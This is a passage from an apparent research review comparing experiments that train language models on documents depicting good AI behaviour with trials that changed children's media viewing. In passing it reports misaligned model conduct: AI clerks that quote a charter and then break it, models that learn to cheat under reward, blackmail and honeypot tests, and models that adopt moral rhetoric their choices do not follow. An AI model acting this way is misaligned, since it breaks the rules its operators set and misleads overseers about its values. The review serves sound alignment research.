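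Later training can even weaken rules that it leaves out. In another experiment, the team wrote documents about a fictional programming language called Python 4, which has unusual rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Later training examples used four of these rules and left out four others. As this training went on, models of every size used the first four rules more often and the other four less often.

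The charter documents had less influence when the model was trained with reinforcement learning than with worked examples. The team tested this on a 26-billion-parameter model, rewarding choices that fitted both motives. After worked examples, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points according to the paper's text, or about 20 according to its full results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

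### Gains that survived reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a more encouraging result. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They trained the baseline on ordinary chats and agent tasks, and a second version on documents about Claude's constitution followed by the same chats and tasks. They trained the other two on the documents and then on carefully written chats, either about avoiding harm or about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

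The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in a broader automated assessment, which looked for admirable behaviour as well as misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents' effect survives reinforcement learning and combines well with it. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates that effect, because the other versions also had better chats.

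The researchers chose rewards that discouraged misbehaviour, so later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. They accept that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that about 200 million tokens of documents did not protect a 70-billion-parameter model from emergent misalignment after it learned to cheat.

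Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and then on chats that demonstrate them. The tests were deliberately unlike the training. In one, the model played a therapist, and another model playing a client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, the model had to complete tasks under pressure to break the rules. The chats helped on all four safety tests, while the documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. The researchers did not report a reinforcement learning stage.

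The team got this result after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some versions also lost basic abilities, which can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that can no longer use its tools can't misuse them. In one common plot in the early documents, a character criticises something Gemini did and later realises that Gemini was right. The team suspects that this plot's message was muddled.

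In a smaller experiment, the benefit of documents faded quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model trained on documents about animal welfare at first scored nearly twice as high as their model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 2,500 unrelated examples, the two models scored 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 both scored about 52 per cent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain this, because they trained a finished assistant on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues trained a base model on theirs. Google DeepMind also had more success when it started from a model without post-training.

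Order can't be the whole explanation, however. In another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which did start from a base model, ordinary supervised training again greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning did not. Supervised examples may therefore weaken what a model has learned from documents more than reinforcement learning does, at least when neither is related to the documents' subject.

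### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what the documents described, what training came afterwards and how the researchers tested the models.

| Experiment | Documents | Later training | Effect of good documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs facing dilemmas | General and safety chats, preference tuning | Large but reduced on similar dilemmas |
| OpenAI | The same | Reasoning, with no safety training | Present on similar dilemmas, little different from bad documents elsewhere |
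| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Chats, then rewards for harmlessness | Lasted on honeypots and broader tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Chats showing the same traits | Helped on most unfamiliar tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Clerks who follow a charter | Examples that were ambiguous or conflicted | Strong with ambiguous examples, mostly lost with conflicting ones |

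The direction of later training probably explains a large part of the disagreement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed their documents with training that supported the same conduct, and the benefit lasted. In the clerk experiment, the benefit collapsed after training on a few examples of the opposite conduct. OpenAI's reasoning training neither supported nor opposed the conduct in its documents, which had a lasting effect only on familiar dilemmas. Good documents may therefore work best as preparation for good post-training, and we should not expect them to make up for bad post-training.

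The kind of document may also matter. OpenAI used short pieces about many invented AIs, each facing a single choice, while Anthropic wrote at length about Claude, the character the model would later play. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about animal welfare had more effect when they said that AI assistants care about animals than when they did not mention AI. However, Baines and colleagues found that a model followed the charter more often only when the prompt spelled out the rules. Reminding the model that it was an AI dispatcher, or telling it to follow the charter without listing the rules, had no clear benefit.

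The choice of tests makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings look further apart than they are. Both companies used the blackmail scenario and found that good documents improved behaviour in it. OpenAI also found that good documents did better than bad ones in that scenario, but it averaged over a wider range of tasks, most of which showed no such advantage. Anthropic relied heavily on the blackmail scenario and others like it. Scores on its broader automated assessment also improved, however, so the choice of tests can't explain the whole difference.

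Timing is another possible cause. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents' effect might last longer if they were introduced earlier in training. Sam and colleagues found some support for this with other safety material. After extra training on mathematics, their models were safest in ordinary use if the safety material had been introduced at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, rather than later. But in the original experiment, the effect of good documents lasted almost as well when they were added only in the final stage as when they were included throughout.

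Some of the disagreement may come from the models and settings each team used. O'Brien and colleagues could not reliably reproduce their own results at other model sizes, and Baines and colleagues found that documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters. Exchanging the documents would be a direct way to separate these explanations. If OpenAI's model behaved better on agent tasks after reading Anthropic's documents and then going through the same reasoning training, the content of the documents would be the most likely cause. If it did not, later training would be the better explanation.

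## Where the human evidence fails to transfer to language models

Psychologists were studying good and bad examples decades before anyone trained a language model, so research on people might seem able to settle what the model experiments leave open. An argument from people to models would run as follows:

1. Good depictions shape people more than bad ones do.
2. Language models learn from depictions in a relevantly similar way.
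3. Developers should therefore add good examples to the training text rather than remove bad ones.

It is doubtful that depictions of good behaviour influence people more than depictions of bad behaviour. Hearold's meta-analysis supports the claim, but Mares reached the opposite conclusion ten years later. Comparisons between studies of the same type find that the two effects are similar in size. Averages also hide differences between viewers. For example, Mares expects groups that value machismo to react differently to a scene of two men deciding not to fight than groups that value talking through a quarrel.

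Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the first premise covers only adding depictions, and the developer could also remove bad ones. Suppose that adding kind programmes raises a child's behaviour score by 3 points and adding violent ones lowers it by 2. If the child already watches so much violence that removing it would raise the score by 5, removal is the better choice, even though adding kind programmes had a larger effect than adding violent ones. In the 1996 content analysis that Mares cites, 66 per cent of children's programmes contained violence that could have been removed.

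### Trials that cut or replaced children's viewing

Most media studies show people something extra. Only a few have tried to reduce what children already watch.

*Modifying media content for preschool children* (Christakis, Garrison and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 565 families of children aged three to five. The researchers helped half the families replace violent programmes with prosocial and educational ones, without trying to reduce total screen time. According to Seattle Children's, the hospital where Christakis works, these families received monthly programme guides and a sample DVD, and a case manager contacted them regularly for a year. The other families received advice on healthy eating.

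After six months, the children on the "media diet" scored 2.11 points better on a scale of social competence and behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 3.44). Boys from low-income families seemed to gain the most (6.48 points), but that estimate is very uncertain (1.60 to 11.37). The effects had not noticeably shrunk after a year, although the effect on aggressive and disruptive behaviour was no longer statistically significant.

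This is good evidence that changing what children watch can improve how they behave, but the trial both reduced violent programmes and added prosocial and educational ones, so the effects can't be separated. Seattle Children's reports that violent viewing rose in the comparison group, while prosocial and educational viewing rose in the intervention group. The researchers also encouraged parents to watch with their children, which may help by itself. To isolate the effect of removing violence, they would have needed a third group that replaced violent programmes with neutral ones, much as Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with random text.

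A programme in German schools came closer to removing violent media without replacing it. *Efficacy of an Intervention to Reduce the Use of Media Violence* by Möller, Krahé and colleagues (2012) reports its first results, and *Breaking the vicious cycle of media violence use and aggression* (2015) follows 627 pupils for 30 months. Pupils who took the five-week programme were still using violent media less at the end, while their use of other media had not changed. They reported less physical aggression than the comparison group after 18 months. The 2015 paper reports no effect on relational aggression, and no difference in physical aggression at 30 months.

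Pupils who had cut their violent viewing more by the seventh month tended to be less aggressive later, as one would expect if the viewing mattered. However, Möller and colleagues attributed an earlier effect of the programme to pupils finding aggression less acceptable. A pupil persuaded by the lessons that fighting is wrong might both avoid violent films and report fewer fights, even if the films had no effect on aggression.

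*Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 89 families with 181 children either to carry on as usual or to give up almost all leisure screen use for two weeks. Children in the second group handed over their phones and tablets and had at most three hours a week on other screens. Their total score for emotional and behavioural difficulties improved by 1.67 points more than the other group's (*d* = 0.53), and their prosocial score rose by 0.84 on a ten-point scale.

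Reducing children's screen time resembles a filter that deletes every mention of AI, good or bad. But a child, unlike a model, can spend the freed time with family, and Schmidt-Persson and colleagues suggest that this extra time together may explain the benefit. The parents who rated the children also knew which group the children were in. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a further trial, describes the results of earlier smartphone trials as inconclusive and lists content, lost sleep, less exercise and less time with friends as possible causes of harm.

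The trials give some reason to think that removing bad depictions helps children. None tested whether it helps less than adding good ones, and the argument depends on that being true.

### Norms and punishment outside the screen

A child who copies a punch from television soon learns what parents, teachers and other children think of it. Pretraining has no equivalent of this feedback, since the loss falls by the same amount whether a model correctly predicts a cruel act or an equally likely kind one.

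Depictions of both kinds should matter more to a model during pretraining than to a child, because the model has little else to learn from. But Rushton's reason to expect more from good depictions is that people reward kindness, and nobody rewards a model for kindness during pretraining. Developers do reward good conduct in post-training, so good depictions may regain some of their advantage then. This fits the finding that the effects of documents depicting good behaviour lasted best when later training supported the same behaviour.

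Training text contains a great deal about norms, including laws, advice columns and arguments about who behaved badly. A model can learn from these what people approve of, but no community enforces these norms on it. *Reading the Room* (2026) makes the related criticism that current alignment methods train models towards a fixed target, while human norms keep changing and communities enforce them.

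The same paper discusses over-imitation, children's tendency to copy steps that serve no purpose. Children often do this because they are unsure how something works and infer that the adult is showing them the proper way to do it. Adults mostly demonstrate behaviour they approve of, so over-imitation probably strengthens good examples more than bad ones. A language model has no teacher demonstrating behaviour to it, so it has to infer from other text whether an act in a story is customary or exceptional.

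### Vividness and attention

The argument that bad depictions have more influence because they are more vivid is also weaker for language models. The training loss has no term for excitement, and training doesn't skip dull scenes as a human viewer might. This difference favours good depictions, because they can influence a model without being exciting.

Some of the imbalance could return because unexpected acts change a model more than predictable ones, and because writers give some events more space than others. If a novelist spends 600 tokens on a fight and 30 on the apology, the model has twenty times as many tokens about the fight to learn from. A developer who commissions synthetic documents can control both factors, for instance by asking for a long, detailed account of how the AI reached a good decision.

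Arousal does not always favour bad behaviour in people. In *Impact of dramatized television entertainment on adult males*, men watched one of five types of programme for a week. Those who saw mainly helpful behaviour had less aggressive moods and behaved less hurtfully than a comparison group. There was also some evidence that the men who were more moved by these programmes were in less aggressive moods. A moving story about kindness may therefore affect people in a way that it would not affect a model, which is not moved as they are.

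### Who chooses the material

People choose most of what they watch, which makes surveys hard to interpret and interventions hard to deliver. The Seattle researchers supported families for a year and still changed only part of what the children watched. A developer, by contrast, can decide exactly which documents a model trains on.

Language models cannot select their own pretraining text, whereas people choose much of what they watch and read. Adding and removing text are therefore both more effective than the equivalent changes to people's media, so this difference does not favour either approach. It does make the model experiments easier to trust in one respect, because self-selection cannot explain their results.

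### Which character the learner takes itself to be

A boy who watches a film about a burglar knows that he is not the burglar, but he may still identify with some characters more than others. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found a link between watching violent television at preschool age and behaviour problems in adolescence only among boys. It suggests that boys identify with violent characters because most of those characters are male. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that identification caused the link.

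A language model has to infer the role of an AI assistant from its training text, so a story about a murderous ship's computer could influence it more than a story about a burglar influences a boy. Good portrayals of AI could have more influence for the same reason. Removing the bad portrayals leaves the role less well defined, which may be why the model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered text scored closer to chance on a personality test.

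This difference gives a stronger reason than the others to add good depictions to a model's training text, because they can fill a gap that removing bad ones leaves open, and children have no such gap. The advice to developers could therefore be right even if good and bad television affect children equally.

### The amount of exposure

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Widely used language models train on trillions of words. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of documents depicting good behaviour through training. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 50 times the higher estimate for a twelve-year-old.

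Effects measured per story cannot transfer from children to language models, because children learn much more from each example. One frightening film might stay with a child for years, while one story among billions of documents will rarely change a model noticeably. A developer therefore has to add or remove documents in bulk. Adding is more practical, because a language model can write new documents cheaply, while a filter has to judge every document in the collection.

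Share of exposure may be a better basis for comparison than number of words. Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) reports that American children aged eight and under spend about two and a half hours a day on screens, or about 900 hours a year. A ten-minute laboratory film is about 1/5,500 of that. The good documents made up about one per cent of the model's training text, which is equivalent to about nine hours of a child's yearly screen time.

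That is close to the ten hours of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* in the Head Start study, where viewing alone changed little. By this crude measure, we would have expected from the human evidence a much weaker effect than Tice and colleagues found.

### What the tests measure

Researchers usually watch what children do soon after a film. *Positive Effects of Prosocial Cartoon Viewing on Aggression Among Children*, for example, measured only short-term effects. Many tests of models instead record which of two written options the model picks. This is like asking a child which of two boys did the right thing. A five-year-old might answer correctly and still take a forbidden toy.

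This difference makes good depictions look more powerful in models than they may be, because a good document can teach a model which answer sounds responsible. The gap between answering and acting could be smaller in a model than in a person, since a model does both by predicting tokens, but it still exists. The AI clerks in the shipping experiment could recite their charter and still choose the cheapest crew.

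*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers an explanation for such cases. Human raters, and the AI systems used in their place, tend to reward answers that mention human rights, universal principles and reducing harm. Models can therefore learn to write this way about any moral dilemma, whether or not those principles guide their choices. The paper also cites work in which reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved results on unfamiliar problems, so models may be able to learn more than the rhetoric.

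### Should developers raise models like children?

Some researchers think the comparison with children is a useful guide despite these differences. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build values into a model from the first token rather than correct it after pretraining. They object that a model now reads human conversations as an outsider and becomes a "mixture of personas". They propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick*, studies with a teacher and learns about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would progress from simple to complex, as it does at school.

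Aydin and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no experiments. They caution against relying too much on human analogies, though they add that people are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence. But nearly all children have a body, a family and a gradual education, so a developer cannot learn from their development which of these a model could do without.

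Other tests of parts of the analogy have had mixed results. The analogy implies that early lessons should have the deepest effect. Sam and colleagues found some advantage in introducing safety material early, but Tice and colleagues found that, in tests before post-training, documents depicting good behaviour worked at least as well when the model saw them only at the end of pretraining. The analogy also implies that taking part teaches more than watching, and demonstrations in the assistant's role do seem stronger than depictions. But if watching is a poor way to acquire values, as Aydin and colleagues suggest, that is a reason to expect less from stories about good AIs, at least unless they are rewritten in the first person.

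Other work finds similarities in how children and models learn language. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose language grew rapidly more complex between the simulated ages of one and two, as a child's does. It also reports that models' internal representations change during training in an order similar to that of the brain as it matures. These findings concern grammar and words, and a model could learn those as a child does but learn honesty in some other way.

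*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) is more sceptical even about language. Models learn by predicting fixed text, whereas children interact with people who adjust to them. Two systems can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, so similar learning curves do not show that the mechanism is shared. The paper recommends changing the training data or its order and checking whether the model's development changes as the theory being tested predicts.

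### What seems to carry over

Three findings do appear in both fields. Depictions have the most effect when the test resembles what they show, and their effects usually extend only to similar situations. Explaining the behaviour often helps, as with a 30-second introduction to children's television and carefully reasoned advice for Claude.

Examples have more effect in situations that resemble them, for both people and models. This is weak evidence that the two learn alike, because almost anything that learns from examples shows the same pattern. A simple program that estimates house prices from sales in one city will do better on similar houses there than on farms. The same fact explains why the effects of examples usually don't spread to very different situations. Models can be an exception, since training an assistant to give bad advice about cars can lead it to recommend robbery. Nothing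 in the media research suggests that a film about careless mechanics would lead its viewers to recommend robbery.

Some similarities may come from the material rather than the learner. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained small models on transcripts of what individual children heard from six months to three years old. The features of speech associated with better models were broadly those that help children learn language, including how people interact with the child. Children also tended to learn the words that the models could predict more easily. Good teaching material might therefore help both kinds of learner even if they use it differently. The models did acceptably on grammar but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world, perhaps because a transcript leaves out what the child can see and touch.

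Explanations of bad behaviour could work quite differently for language models than for children. An adult can help a young child connect a bad act with its outcome either before or after the story. The order matters more for a model, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. An explanation at the start of a document changes the context in which the bad act occurs. If the explanation comes at the end, the model still learns from predicting it, but it cannot change what the model learns from predicting the act.

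Experimenters could test how far the similarity goes by giving models the same stories with the explanation first, last, missing or replaced by filler of equal length. If explanations help models for the same reason they help children, they should help weaker models most, particularly with stories whose moral is unstated. If filler works nearly as well, as it partly did when de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers in boxes, at least some of the benefit has little to do with understanding.
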